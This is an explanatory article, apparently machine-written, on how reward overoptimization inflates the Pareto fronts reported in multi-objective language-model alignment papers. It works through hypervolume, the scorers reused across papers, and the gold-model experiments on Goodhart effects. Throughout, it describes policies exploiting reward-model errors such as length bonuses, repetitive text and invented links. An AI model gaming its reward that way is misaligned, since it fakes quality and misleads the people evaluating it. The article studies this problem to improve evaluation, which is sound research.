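# Reward overoptimization in reported Pareto fronts for multi-objective language model alignment

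## What is a Pareto front of language models, and what do its axes measure?

Multi-objective alignment trains language models for goals that conflict. A chatbot that answers every question in full will sometimes help with something dangerous, but refusing every doubtful request would make it safe and not very useful. Researchers in this field build a model, or a family of models, that offers a range of compromises between the goals. They plot this range as a Pareto front, a curve that shows, for example, how much harmlessness is lost with each gain in helpfulness. They then compare methods by their curves and judge the one whose curve lies furthest out to be the best.

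The positions on such a plot usually come from reward models, which are learned scorers that stand in for human judgement. Often these are the same models whose scores the training was meant to raise. A curve can therefore move outward because the responses improved, or because training may have produced responses that score higher than they deserve. Researchers call the second case reward overoptimization, which means continuing to raise a reward model's score after the true objective, such as how helpful people find the responses, has stopped improving.

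### Turning comparisons into a score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Seen this way, the model in training goes by the name of policy. Pushing a policy towards "helpful" takes a number for helpfulness, and the usual way to get one starts from comparisons: people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, set out the standard recipe. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the gap between their rewards r:

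P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over all collected pairs.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. The score therefore has no natural zero, which causes problems later on. The pairs also come from a limited pool, typically responses that the starting model wrote, so the reward model's scores for kinds of responses that nobody compared are extrapolations.

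Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, most often PPO (proximal policy optimization), makes the high-scoring ones more likely. To keep the policy from drifting far, the objective also charges for distance from the reference model π₀, the model from which training starts:

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

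The average of that logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, give the exact solution for a policy that can take any form. Each response's probability is its probability under π₀ times exp(r(x, y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If one response scores a point higher than another, whether or not the higher score is deserved, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

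### Dominance, weights and sweeps

When there are several objectives, each has its own reward model, and each policy gets a list of average scores, one per objective. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. For example, a policy scoring (2, 2) dominates one scoring (2, 1), but if two policies score (1, 3) and (3, 1), neither dominates the other. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of scores of all Pareto-optimal policies.

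"No other policy" has to mean no other attainable policy, and nobody knows what is attainable. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) points out that a better starting model or a better algorithm could push the whole front outward, so the front only makes sense relative to a training procedure. Papers plot an empirical front, meaning the best points that some method reached.

The usual way to find such points is linear scalarization. Pick a weight vector, a set of non-negative numbers summing to one that say how much each objective counts, and train the policy to maximize the weighted sum of its average rewards, minus the penalty. (*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) states this in a more general form, in which any measure of deviation from the reference model can replace the KL divergence.)

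Suppose only three policies exist, scoring (1, 3), (2.5, 2.5) and (3, 1), and the first objective has weight w. Ignoring the penalty, their weighted sums are 3 − 2w, 2.5 and 1 + 2w. The first policy has the highest sum when w is below 0.25, the second when w is between 0.25 and 0.75, and the third when w is above 0.75, so varying w from 0 to 1 traces the front.

If every weight is positive, the policy with the largest weighted sum cannot be dominated, because any policy that dominated it would have a larger sum. This guarantee weakens at an end of the front, where one objective has all the weight. The other objective's score no longer affects the sum there, so another policy may score higher on that objective without scoring lower on the first.

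Weighted sums can also miss points on the front. If the balanced policy scores (1.8, 1.8) instead, neither of the others dominates it, but no weighting selects it because one of the others always reaches a sum of at least 2. Zhong and colleagues prove that this problem goes away in theory. A policy that flips a coin between (1, 3) and (3, 1) averages (2, 2), and if all such mixtures are available, the attainable scores form a convex set, so a full sweep of the weights recovers the whole front. Lee and colleagues call this assumption an idealization for any single parameterized model, which seems right, but it does explain why the field is comfortable with weighted sums.

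In practice, sweeps are coarse, and those with two objectives commonly use 11 weight vectors, in steps of 0.1. Lee and colleagues show how responses change with the weights, using a prompt that asks which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, their policy lists animals such as deer, ducks and elk. At equal weights, it gives a similar list and adds a reminder to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declines to answer. Each plotted point is an average of reward scores over many such responses.

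### How researchers produce a front

The direct method, called MORLHF (multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback), uses a separate reinforcement learning run for every weight vector. In a two-objective comparison by Lee and colleagues, the eleven MORLHF runs took 101.94 GPU hours on a model with seven billion parameters, while their own single-model method took 8.95. Most other methods are designed to avoid this much computation.

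Rewarded Soups (Rame et al.) trains one model per reward from a shared starting point, then averages the models' parameters in the proportions set by the weight vector. Experiments show that this works for models fine-tuned from the same start, but theory only partly explains why.

Other methods train one model and tell it which compromise to make. *Rewards-in-Context*, by Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), writes each training response's reward scores into its prompt and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the response. When the model is used, a formula converts the user's weights into target scores, which go into the prompt in the same place. Panacea instead builds the weight vector into the network, as entries in the small trainable matrices it adds to each layer. MAESTRO, by Lee and colleagues, is the newest method here. It puts the weights into words ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful") and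 concentrates training on the weightings for which the current policy performs worst.

MODPO, from Zhou and colleagues, extends direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparison pairs with a classification loss instead of reinforcement learning. It adds the remaining objectives as a margin computed from their reward models. MODPO still needs one model per weight vector, but in their safety experiment each took 4.0 GPU hours, compared with 13.8 for MORLHF.

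Finally, one can combine the models during decoding. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen et al., 2024) introduces multi-objective decoding (MOD), which runs all the single-objective models side by side. It raises each model's next-token probabilities to the power of that model's weight, multiplies the results across models and picks the highest-scoring token. One can change the weighting without retraining, but must keep every model in memory.

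These methods differ in how directly they use the reward models. Reinforcement learning optimizes the reward score itself. Rewards-in-Context trains a model to imitate responses labelled with their scores, and in its later rounds keeps only responses that clear a threshold on at least one reward model. Parameter averaging and MOD do not use a reward model when they combine models, but if those models were trained with PPO, the combination inherits any behaviour they learned because it raised the reward score.

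### Hypervolume, worked by hand

Two fronts often cross, and then you can't tell which is better by looking at them. The most common single-number measure for comparing them is the hypervolume, the area (or volume, for three or more objectives) that a front dominates above a chosen reference point.

With the reference point at (0, 0), each of the points (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) dominates the rectangle between itself and the origin. The hypervolume is the area these rectangles cover together, counting overlaps once. Along the horizontal axis, the covered region is 3 high from 0 to 1, 2 high from 1 to 2, and 1 high from 2 to 3, so the hypervolume is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

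Now suppose the scorer for the first objective mistakenly rates the last policy 4 instead of 3. The point moves to (4, 1), the last strip becomes two units wide, and the hypervolume rises by 17% to 7, although no response has improved. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020), a survey of the measure, defines a point's contribution as the area that it alone adds to the set. The error has doubled the last point's contribution from 1 to 2.

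*Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) describes hypervolume as the only common indicator that always gives a higher value to a set of points that dominates another, which is a good reason for its popularity. But the value, and the size of any error in it, depends on the reference point. In the example above, a reference point of (1, 1) gives a hypervolume of 1 both before and after the mistake, so the error does not show. With (0, −1), the hypervolume goes from 9 to 11, and the same error counts double. The choice of reference point can even change which set ranks higher. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives two sets of points where the first leads by 44 to 40 under one reference point and trails by 48 to 49 under another.

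Hypervolume is measured from a reference point, and reward scores have no natural zero to use as one. Lee and colleagues take the lowest score that any compared method obtained on each objective and subtract a tenth of the range, so adding one bad method to the comparison can change every method's hypervolume. Rame and colleagues measure the area on the other side of the curve, where lower is better. Hypervolumes from different papers are not comparable, and differences within a paper are hard to interpret without knowing the reference point.

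### New prompts, same scorer

The axes have labels like "helpful" and "humorous", but they measure something narrower. Lee and colleagues write that each objective is "defined operationally by the reward model that scores it". Their humor axis is the output of a classifier that separates humorous from non-humorous text, and in practice it scores brief, casual replies higher than long ones. In one experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the conciseness axis is just a function of response length.

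Even the amount of conflict between objectives on the plot depends on which reward models do the scoring. Lee and colleagues scored responses from a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and counted how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. The harmlessness and helpfulness models agreed on 26% of pairs from a public set of chatbot dialogues, a strong disagreement that leaves room for a long front. The models for summary quality and faithfulness agreed on about 44%, close to the 50% expected by chance. When they trained against a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO's front collapsed to a single point.

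Papers avoid testing on the training prompts. Yang and colleagues, for example, draw 2,000 prompts from a test set, average the score on each reward dimension, and judge a method better if its curve lies farther out. But the reward models used for this test are the same ones whose scores went into the training data.

Held-out prompts show whether a policy's behaviour carries over to new questions, but not whether that behaviour is good. A reward model's score can be treated as the true value plus an error. If the error comes from something general, such as a bonus for length or for a stock phrase of refusal, a policy that has learned to exploit it will get the bonus on new prompts too, as long as the same reward model scores them. Using 2,000 test prompts instead of 200 reduces the sampling noise but not the bonus, so the score stays inflated while its error bar narrows.

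Shi and colleagues warn that, because of overoptimization, "solely showing higher rewards is not a complete argument" for a new method, and they print sample responses alongside their curves. The samples help a reader spot gibberish, but they cannot measure how much of a front reflects real improvement. That requires human raters or a held-out reward model, meaning one that scores the same objective but was not used to train or select the policy.

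## Which reward models score the published fronts?

Most published fronts are scored without human raters or a held-out reward model. The table below covers ten evaluations from six papers. In six of the ten evaluations, the plotted scores come from the same reward models (or, for image captions, the same metrics) that supplied the training signal, and in a seventh they probably do.

The previous section introduced Rewarded Soups and MODPO, and the other four papers are newer. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, but balances the objectives' gradients (the directions in parameter space that raise each score fastest) instead of adding up the scores. The method is called GAPO, and the version that accepts a weight vector is called P-GAPO. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a separate model for each weight vector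 on about 150 high-scoring responses. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a large model frozen and steers its decoding with another model. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs no training, so its row describes the trained methods that the paper runs for comparison.

| Evaluation | Policy | Training signal | Scorer behind the front | Other check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
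| Rame and colleagues, text tasks | LLaMA-7B | Two to four public reward models | The same | None in the main text |
| Rame and colleagues, image captions | Captioning network | Word-overlap metrics | The same | Metrics left out of training |
| Zhou and colleagues, synthetic safety | Alpaca-7B | Comparisons labelled by two gold reward models | The gold reward models | KL divergence |
| Zhou and colleagues, safety with human labels | Alpaca-7B | Human comparisons | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 win rates | Sample responses |
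| Zhou and colleagues, long answers | LLaMA-7B | Error detectors, human comparisons | The detectors and the learned preference model | Sample responses |
| Li and colleagues, P-GAPO | Mistral-7B | Public reward and cost models | The same | GPT-4o, but not on the front |
| Gu and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | Responses selected by public reward models | The same | Rate of collapsed text |
| Lin and colleagues, safety | Alpaca-7B and 65B, steered by a 7B model | Labelled comparisons | Two public reward models | Sample responses |
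| Lin and colleagues, assistant | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, steered by a 1.1B model | Labelled comparisons | Three public reward models | None in the main text |
| Luo and colleagues, trained baselines | Qwen3-8B | Public helpfulness and humor scorers | The same | Sample responses |

Li and colleagues say they evaluate with the same reward and cost models they used for fine-tuning, for "consistency and comparability across evaluation phases". The cost model scores harm, so they flip its sign to measure harmlessness. Comparability does require scoring all methods the same way, but the scorers need not be the ones used in fine-tuning. They also use these two scorers to test single models on prompts from HH-RLHF, a set of Anthropic chatbot dialogues that those models were not trained on. Two variants of GAPO had almost equal average scores on those prompts, 11.19 and 11.23, but GPT-4o clearly preferred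 one of them on a different set of prompts. GPT-4o did not judge the models on the P-GAPO front.

Zhou and colleagues use three kinds of evaluation in one paper. In the synthetic experiment, two public "gold" reward models replace human annotators. They relabel 10,000 comparisons, each method learns from those labels, and the gold models' scores are the axes of the plot. Exploiting errors in a learned reward model does not raise a policy's scores on this plot unless the gold models share those errors. In the experiment with human labels, the axes are win rates judged by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. For long-form question answering, Zhou and colleagues considered GPT evaluation too costly and used the training reward models instead.

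The safety front in *PARM* is harder to classify. The model that steers decoding learns from labelled comparisons, and two other reward models score the result, so training doesn't directly optimize the plotted scores. Lin and colleagues call the scorers oracles, but they come from BeaverTails, a project that collected human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and the comparisons come from the same line of work. The steering model and the scorers have probably learned from many of the same annotators, perhaps from some of the same pairs. If so, an annotator habit, such as treating longer answers as more helpful, would affect both.

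The separation probably disappears in Lin and colleagues' assistant experiment, which trains on HH-RLHF with humor as a third objective. Gu and colleagues had to leave MODPO out of their own three-objective experiment because no humor comparisons were available for that dataset. *PARM*'s humor labels therefore presumably came from the humor scorer, which also produces the scores on the humor axis.

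### The same few scorers

Luo and colleagues name their two scorers, a helpfulness reward model built on GPT-2-large and a classifier called humor-no-humor. They justify the choice by citing earlier use in the Rewards-in-Context and MOD papers. Lin and colleagues also follow the Rewards-in-Context paper, scoring helpfulness, harmlessness and humor with three open reward models, and Gu and colleagues use three models with the same labels. Safety papers have their own standard set. Zhou and colleagues and Lin and colleagues use the two BeaverTails models, while Li and colleagues use a reward model and a cost model from Safe RLHF, a project that shares many researchers with BeaverTails.

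Reusing scorers makes sense because they are free, run on modest hardware, and let researchers compare a new method with an old one on the same axes. But GPT-2-large dates from 2019 and has fewer than a billion parameters, while the policies in the 2026 comparison have eight billion. A scorer of that size can probably distinguish an answer from a refusal, but it is much less likely to detect an error in an explanation of nuclear fission.

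Because papers reuse the same reward models, their reported gains on the same axis also don't independently confirm each other. If humor-no-humor favours brief, casual replies, as the humor classifier in Lee and colleagues' experiments did, every method that learns to write such replies will seem to have learned some humor in every paper that uses this scorer. Researchers also tune and select methods on these scorers before publishing, which favours methods that happen to suit the scorers. Lee and colleagues, however, also re-scored MAESTRO's fronts with other reward models.

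The scorers' arbitrary scales affect the summary numbers too. Besides hypervolume, Lin and colleagues report the mean inner product, which is the weighted sum of the reward scores, averaged over all the weight vectors. A high value is supposed to show that the policy follows the user's weights. On the safety task, *PARM* reaches 2.59 and its closest predecessor, GenARM, reaches 0.80, which the paper describes as an increase of 223.8%. The difference of 1.79 is meaningful on these two scorers' scales, but the percentage isn't, because reward scores have no natural zero. If 10 points were added to every score, both values would rise by exactly 10, since the weights sum to one, and the same improvement, from 10.80 to 12.59, would be about 17%.

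### How directly training uses the scorer

The risk of using the same scorer in training and evaluation depends on how freely each method lets the policy search for responses that the scorer overrates.

Reinforcement learning gives it the most freedom, because the policy keeps writing new responses and can reach kinds of text that nobody had written when the scorer was trained. This applies to MORLHF and to the single-objective models that go into Rewarded Soups. A cleverer way of combining objectives does not change this. P-GAPO updates the parameters θ by

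θ ← θ + η Σᵢ λᵢ ∇Jᵢ / ‖∇Jᵢ‖

where Jᵢ is the learning objective built on scorer i, λᵢ is that objective's weight, and η is the step size. Dividing each gradient by its length keeps one objective from dominating merely because its gradient is large. Each term still points in the direction that raises a scorer's output, whether the rise comes from better answers or from an error.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the starting model scores 2.33 for helpfulness and 1.78 for harmlessness on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset used for fine-tuning. Training on the harmlessness scorer alone changes these scores to −7.21 and 13.05, and the resulting model refuses to answer most prompts. Its harmlessness score is the highest in the comparison. That score is arguably correct, since a refusal does no harm, but few people would want to use the model at this end of the front.

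Selecting responses by score also uses the scorer directly, although it changes no parameters. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses and returns the one with the highest score. Zhou and colleagues ran best-of-n with the scorers they later used for evaluation, called the result "an unfair oracle" and left it out of their main comparison. The objection is sound, but it also applies to the MORLHF models they kept in that comparison, because training on those scorers optimizes the same scores as selecting with them.

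Methods that imitate scored data, such as Rewards-in-Context, have less room to overoptimize the reward models. *ParetoHqD* scores a dataset of about 160,000 prompts and responses, keeps a pool of at least 550 on or near the data's Pareto front, and fine-tunes on the 100 that best match a given weight vector. In a second stage, the partly trained models write new responses, and the method selects another 50. The policy can only imitate existing responses in the first stage, but keeping roughly the top 0.3% of a dataset by score will still favour responses that the scorers overrate. The second stage repeats the selection on model-written responses.

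MODPO's margin compares only responses already in the dataset, so the scorer never rates the policy's own responses during training. Even so, in the question-answering experiments, models trained with most of the weight on avoiding factual errors, or on completeness, sometimes copied whole passages from the source text, a shortcut that raised both scores. Zhou and colleagues dropped completeness from one of their three-objective experiments because the two objectives risked becoming effectively the same.

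Decoding methods depend on what does the guiding. *PARM* draws each next token from the distribution

π(token) ∝ π_frozen(token) × π_guide(token)^(1/β)

where the guide is a language model trained on the comparisons and β controls its influence. If the guide were also the evaluator, each token would be chosen partly to please it. In *PARM* they are separate models, so the exposure comes through whatever data they share. At the far end of the scale are prompting and MATO, which make no use of the evaluation scorers when producing a response.

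Gu and colleagues' results let us check whether more direct exposure leads to better-looking fronts. They ran six methods on Llama-2 7B with two objectives and scored all of them with the public reward models. They also counted collapsed responses, defined as those that have fewer than five words or repeat any short phrase more than three times.

| Method | Use of the scorers in training | Hypervolume | Collapsed responses |
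|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | Reinforcement learning | 0.3777 | 35.4% |
| Rewarded Soups | Reinforcement learning, then parameter averaging | 0.3605 | 31.3% |
| MOD | Reinforcement learning, then combined decoding | 0.3545 | 49.7% |
| MODPO | Margin between existing responses | 0.5074 | 14.0% |
| Rewards-in-Context | Imitation of scored responses | 0.6325 | 41.9% |
| ParetoHqD | Imitation of selected responses | 0.7526 | 7.0% |

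The three methods with the most direct exposure to the scorer have the smallest hypervolumes. Some of the gap may come from the setup, since MORLHF and MODPO had five weight vectors and the other methods had eleven. Extra points can never reduce a hypervolume. But Rewarded Soups and MOD also had eleven. Direct access to the scorer gives a policy more opportunity to exploit it, but evidently does not guarantee that training will raise the score.

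The collapse rates are more worrying for anyone who relies on these axes. Rewards-in-Context has the second-best front even though about two in five of its responses are repetitive or nearly empty. Gu and colleagues couldn't see this in the average reward scores and found it only by counting such responses.

However, supervised fine-tuning had already raised the rate from 18.6% in the base model to 35.7% before any reinforcement learning, so the collapse shouldn't be read as reward exploitation. Gu and colleagues blame weighted sums, which they think teach a model conflicting patterns. But in their ablation, when they kept the weighted sum and trained on only the top-ranked examples, the rate fell to 6.7%, close to the 6.1% from their own selection rule at the same stage. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the small, filtered training set.

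### A front as protection against the wrong reward

Rame and colleagues argue that a front over imperfect scorers should still be useful. They accept that the training reward is only a proxy for what the user wants, so they train on several proxies, build the whole range of compromises between them, and let the user choose afterwards.

Their Lemma 1 formalizes this for a user whose true reward is a weighted sum Σᵢ μᵢRᵢ of the proxy rewards R₁, …, Rₙ, with non-negative weights that sum to one. If the models obtained by averaging parameters cover the whole Pareto front, then one of them is optimal for this user. This is because some policy that maximizes the weighted sum lies on the front, and by assumption some averaged model achieves the same scores. So a developer who does not know whether a user values completeness and factuality at 70 to 30 or at 40 to 60 can train one model for each quality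 and choose the proportions later.

The coverage assumption holds reasonably well. On news summaries, Rewarded Soups came close to the front from separate reinforcement learning runs (0.367 against 0.340 on a version of hypervolume where lower is better), and on Reddit posts it was slightly ahead (1.176 against 1.186). Both comparisons use the training reward models, which is appropriate because the assumption is about the proxies themselves.

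The other assumption carries more of the weight. The lemma deals with uncertainty about the weights, and it takes for granted that the right reward is some mixture of the proxies. Write each proxy as Rᵢ = Tᵢ + e, where Tᵢ is the true objective and e is an error common to all of them. Since the weights sum to one,

Σᵢ μᵢRᵢ = Σᵢ μᵢTᵢ + e

and the error comes through in full whatever the weights are. Take a short response worth 2 on both objectives and a padded one worth 1.5 on both, and let both scorers add a point for length. The padded response then scores 2.5 against 2 at every possible weighting. Moving along the front cannot help the user, because every model on it has been pushed the same way.

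The defence works better if only one scorer rewards padding, because a user who tries several models can then move towards the other objective. The protection a front gives therefore depends on how much the scorers' errors differ. In the summarization experiments, one reward model targets completeness and the other factuality, so their errors may well differ. For the assistant task, all the reward models came from one open-source project, OpenAssistant. Rame and colleagues note that these models all assess whether an answer is adequate but differ in architecture and training procedure. Shared errors are therefore a much more serious possibility in the assistant task.

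They also acknowledge that proxies "may lack robustness" or be exploited adversarially, and that their theory covers only true rewards that are linear in the proxies. They went beyond the linear case in an image-captioning experiment. Starting from a captioning network already optimized for the CIDEr metric, they trained one copy on BLEU1, which measures how many of a caption's words appear in human reference captions, and another on ROUGE, which measures how much of the references the caption recovers. They then averaged the two copies in varying proportions and scored the results on metrics that neither copy had trained on.

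On these metrics, the mixtures did better than the two endpoints. The best proportion depended on how similar the test metric was to each training metric. For BLEU2, which counts matching word pairs, the best mixture was close to the BLEU1 model. These results are evidence that gains can carry over to a scorer not used in training, which few of the text experiments provide. But all these metrics compare captions with the same human references and mostly reward overlapping words, so an accurate but unusually worded caption will tend to lose points on all of them. Because the metrics share this kind of error, which the lemma cannot remove, the experiment tests transfer between related scorers.

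Another captioning result shows that scoring a network on the metric it was trained on can favor that network. An average of five copies, each trained on a different metric, beat the starting network on every metric except CIDEr, which the starting network had been optimized for.

### When prompting beats training on the scorer

Luo and colleagues found that untrained methods scored better than trained ones on the scorers used for training, so training on a scorer does not reliably inflate its scores. They trained MORLHF, Rewards-in-Context and MOD on Qwen3-8B, using HH-RLHF prompts and the two public scorers for helpfulness and humor. They compared these with methods that do not train the model, the simplest of which describes the two preferences in the prompt and gives each a numerical weight. They then used the same two scorers to evaluate all methods on test prompts, at six weight vectors.

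The trained methods traced smooth, evenly spread fronts, so changing the weights had a predictable effect. But they generally scored lower than the untrained methods. MATO did best, combining high scores with good control. It computes the frozen model's next-token probabilities under each preference description separately, then merges them using weights that it adjusts as it generates the response.

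The two scorers are effectively held-out reward models for the untrained methods, because neither the prompts nor MATO's calculations use them. The comparison favoured the trained methods and they still lost, which is good evidence that prompting a recent model can outperform these particular training runs. It is weaker evidence about training in general, since MORLHF took 143.77 hours here and Rewards-in-Context only 3.4, and a better-tuned run might have scored higher.

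Luo and colleagues suggest that the likely cause is a shift between the training and test distributions, which is a little puzzling because both come from the same dataset. Fine-tuning on HH-RLHF, which dates from 2022, may instead have pulled a much newer model towards the style of older chatbots. This explanation would fit Rewards-in-Context best, since that method learns by imitation.

They also say that the trained methods are more prone to exploit weaknesses in the reward models without producing meaningful responses. As evidence, they print answers to a request for a story about nuclear physics. With 70% of the weight on helpfulness, the MORLHF model plainly explains protons and the strong nuclear force. With 70% on humor, its answer expresses doubt about telling the story, disclaims expertise, and starts to repeat. The Rewards-in-Context model's answer contains two sentences about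 the Big Bang and expresses uncertainty about whether that was the kind of story the user wanted. In MATO's humorous version, a Dr. Atom tries to turn breakfast cereal into energy.

The first two answers are not funny, but it is unclear whether they exploit the humor classifier, because Luo and colleagues give no scores for them. They are examples of overoptimization if the classifier rates hesitant, chatty text highly, and failures of training if it rates them poorly. A training failure would fit better with the low position of the trained fronts. Exploitation should push a front outward on the exploited scorer, so it cannot by itself explain why these fronts fell short.

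Scoring the fronts with a separate judge could have settled the question. Luo and colleagues used two such judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only on another benchmark with 107 preferences, where training a model for each objective was impractical. They did not test the trained methods on that benchmark.

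## How does training against one reward model inflate its score?

At each end of the front, the policy trains against a single reward model. This is the simplest setting for overoptimization and the one researchers have measured most closely. When the score rises, the responses may have improved by less than it indicates, or they may have become worse.

### Lucky errors and unfamiliar responses

Suppose that each score is the response's true value plus a random error unrelated to that value. Best-of-n sampling then favours good responses, but it also favours responses whose errors happen to be positive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show how much of the gain is real when values and errors both follow normal distributions:

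expected true gain = gain in score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

If both variances are 1, half of the gain in score is a gain in true value. Best-of-16 raises the average score by about 2.5 points and the true value by about 1.25, while best-of-100 raises them by about 3.5 and 1.8. The score overstates the improvement, but the responses still get better as n grows. The overstatement could be detected with another reward model whose errors are independent, since its average score for the best-of-16 responses would rise by only 1.25.

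A more serious problem arises when training leads the policy to responses unlike any that the reward model learned from. In an invented example, an answer of L hundred words is worth L − 0.1L², so the best length is 500 words. If annotators compared only answers of 100 to 300 words, they always preferred the longer one, and a reward model that gives 0.8 points per hundred words ranks every pair correctly. Past 500 words, extra length raises the score but lowers the value. An 800-word answer scores 6.4 and a 200-word answer scores 1.6, although both are worth 1.6. Testing the reward model on more pairs from the same pool would not expose the problem, because it would rank them all correctly.

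Gao and colleagues call the selection of lucky errors regressional Goodhart and the failure on unfamiliar responses extremal Goodhart. Both names refer to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that some errors, such as a constant added to every score, do no harm. Other errors can make quality fall from the start, or fall and then recover. How quality changes depends on how the error behaves among the responses that optimization favours. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues on similar grounds that a reward model's accuracy among high-quality responses matters more than its overall accuracy.

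### The gold-model experiment

Finding out when the true value starts to fall takes many more human judgements than most labelling budgets allow. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human annotators with a gold reward model of six billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each reward model, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked both the training score and the gold score.

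Typically, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the training score kept climbing. One sample prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small reward model selected from 10 responses, the top choice was "A sponge", with a training score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 responses, the top choice was an answer about a tornado, with a training score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single prompts are noisy, however. From 30,000 responses, the top choice was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model is also an imperfect judge of riddles, since it scored this answer higher than "A sponge".

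Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores follow smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the reference model. The fitted gold scores, measured from the reference model's average, are

best-of-n sampling: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

where a governs the initial gain and b the later loss. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 at n = 1,000 and 3.2 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. This makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact.

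The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. The table shows this curve for a = 1 and b = 0.5. Training scores in the experiment rose roughly in proportion to d, so the table also includes an invented training score of 1.2d.

| d | KL divergence | Training score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.40 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 3.26 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.80 | 1.23 |
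| 5 | 25 | 6.00 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 8.87 | 0.00 |

The true score peaks at 1.36 when d ≈ 2.72 and has fallen to 0.98 by d = 5, although the training score has almost doubled in between. On a plot of training scores, the worse policy would look much better. By d = 7.39, the policy is no better than the reference model. (The formula is only a description of the data, and it fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

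Gao and colleagues attribute most of the b term to extremal Goodhart. The random errors described above would make the gold score lag behind the training score, but could not make it fall.

A larger reward model helps by shrinking b. With reinforcement learning, the same value of a fitted all the reward model sizes. In the example, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.72 to d = 4.48 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. More data helps too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The policy's size made little difference. A policy with six billion parameters started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its two scores was about the same.

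The KL penalty is the standard safeguard against overoptimization. When Gao and colleagues varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference model. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against distance, much as stopping the training early would. It also raised the training score at any given distance without measurably improving the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their hyperparameters. If it holds more widely, two methods can have the same KL divergence and the same true quality, but one will have a better-looking front because its training scores are higher.

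KL divergence is also a poor way to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning reached the same gold score as best-of-n only at a far higher KL divergence. Zhou and colleagues report KL divergence next to a front, which helps compare runs of one method but cannot show that two methods have overoptimized equally.

### Training on half the data and scoring with the other half

A few months earlier, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) had tested for the same problem without a gold model. The researchers split their human comparisons into two halves and trained separate reward models on each. They then optimized policies against reward models from one half and scored the results with reward models from the other. Both policies and reward models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to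 52 billion parameters.

Scores from the training and held-out reward models agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the held-out model gave lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly with the largest.

The gap between the two scores measures errors specific to one half of the data. As Bai and colleagues acknowledge, it does not capture errors that both halves share. For example, their annotators often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Reward models trained on either half could learn to reward such links, so a policy that invents them could raise both scores without widening the gap. The split test is therefore more likely to understate the inflation than to overstate it.

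Human ratings of successive versions of a policy also rose less than its reward model predicted. Bai and colleagues traced a large part of this shortfall to the fact that the reward model had scored single replies to existing dialogues, while the annotators held whole conversations with the policies. A gap between a reward score and a human rating is therefore not always caused by overoptimization.

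The square root of KL divergence, d, is a natural scale because, for a small change to the policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, while reward grows in proportion to the change itself. Reward should therefore rise linearly with d at first, as it did in their experiments.

Scores were least reliable among good responses. A reward model trained on all the data agreed with annotators on 74% of held-out comparisons between responses from early models, but on only 67% of those between responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Some of the drop may be because good responses are harder to tell apart. To improve the reward model on good responses, Anthropic collected new comparisons from its latest policies and retrained roughly every week. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, annotators preferred the policy whose reward model was trained partly on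 these newer comparisons.

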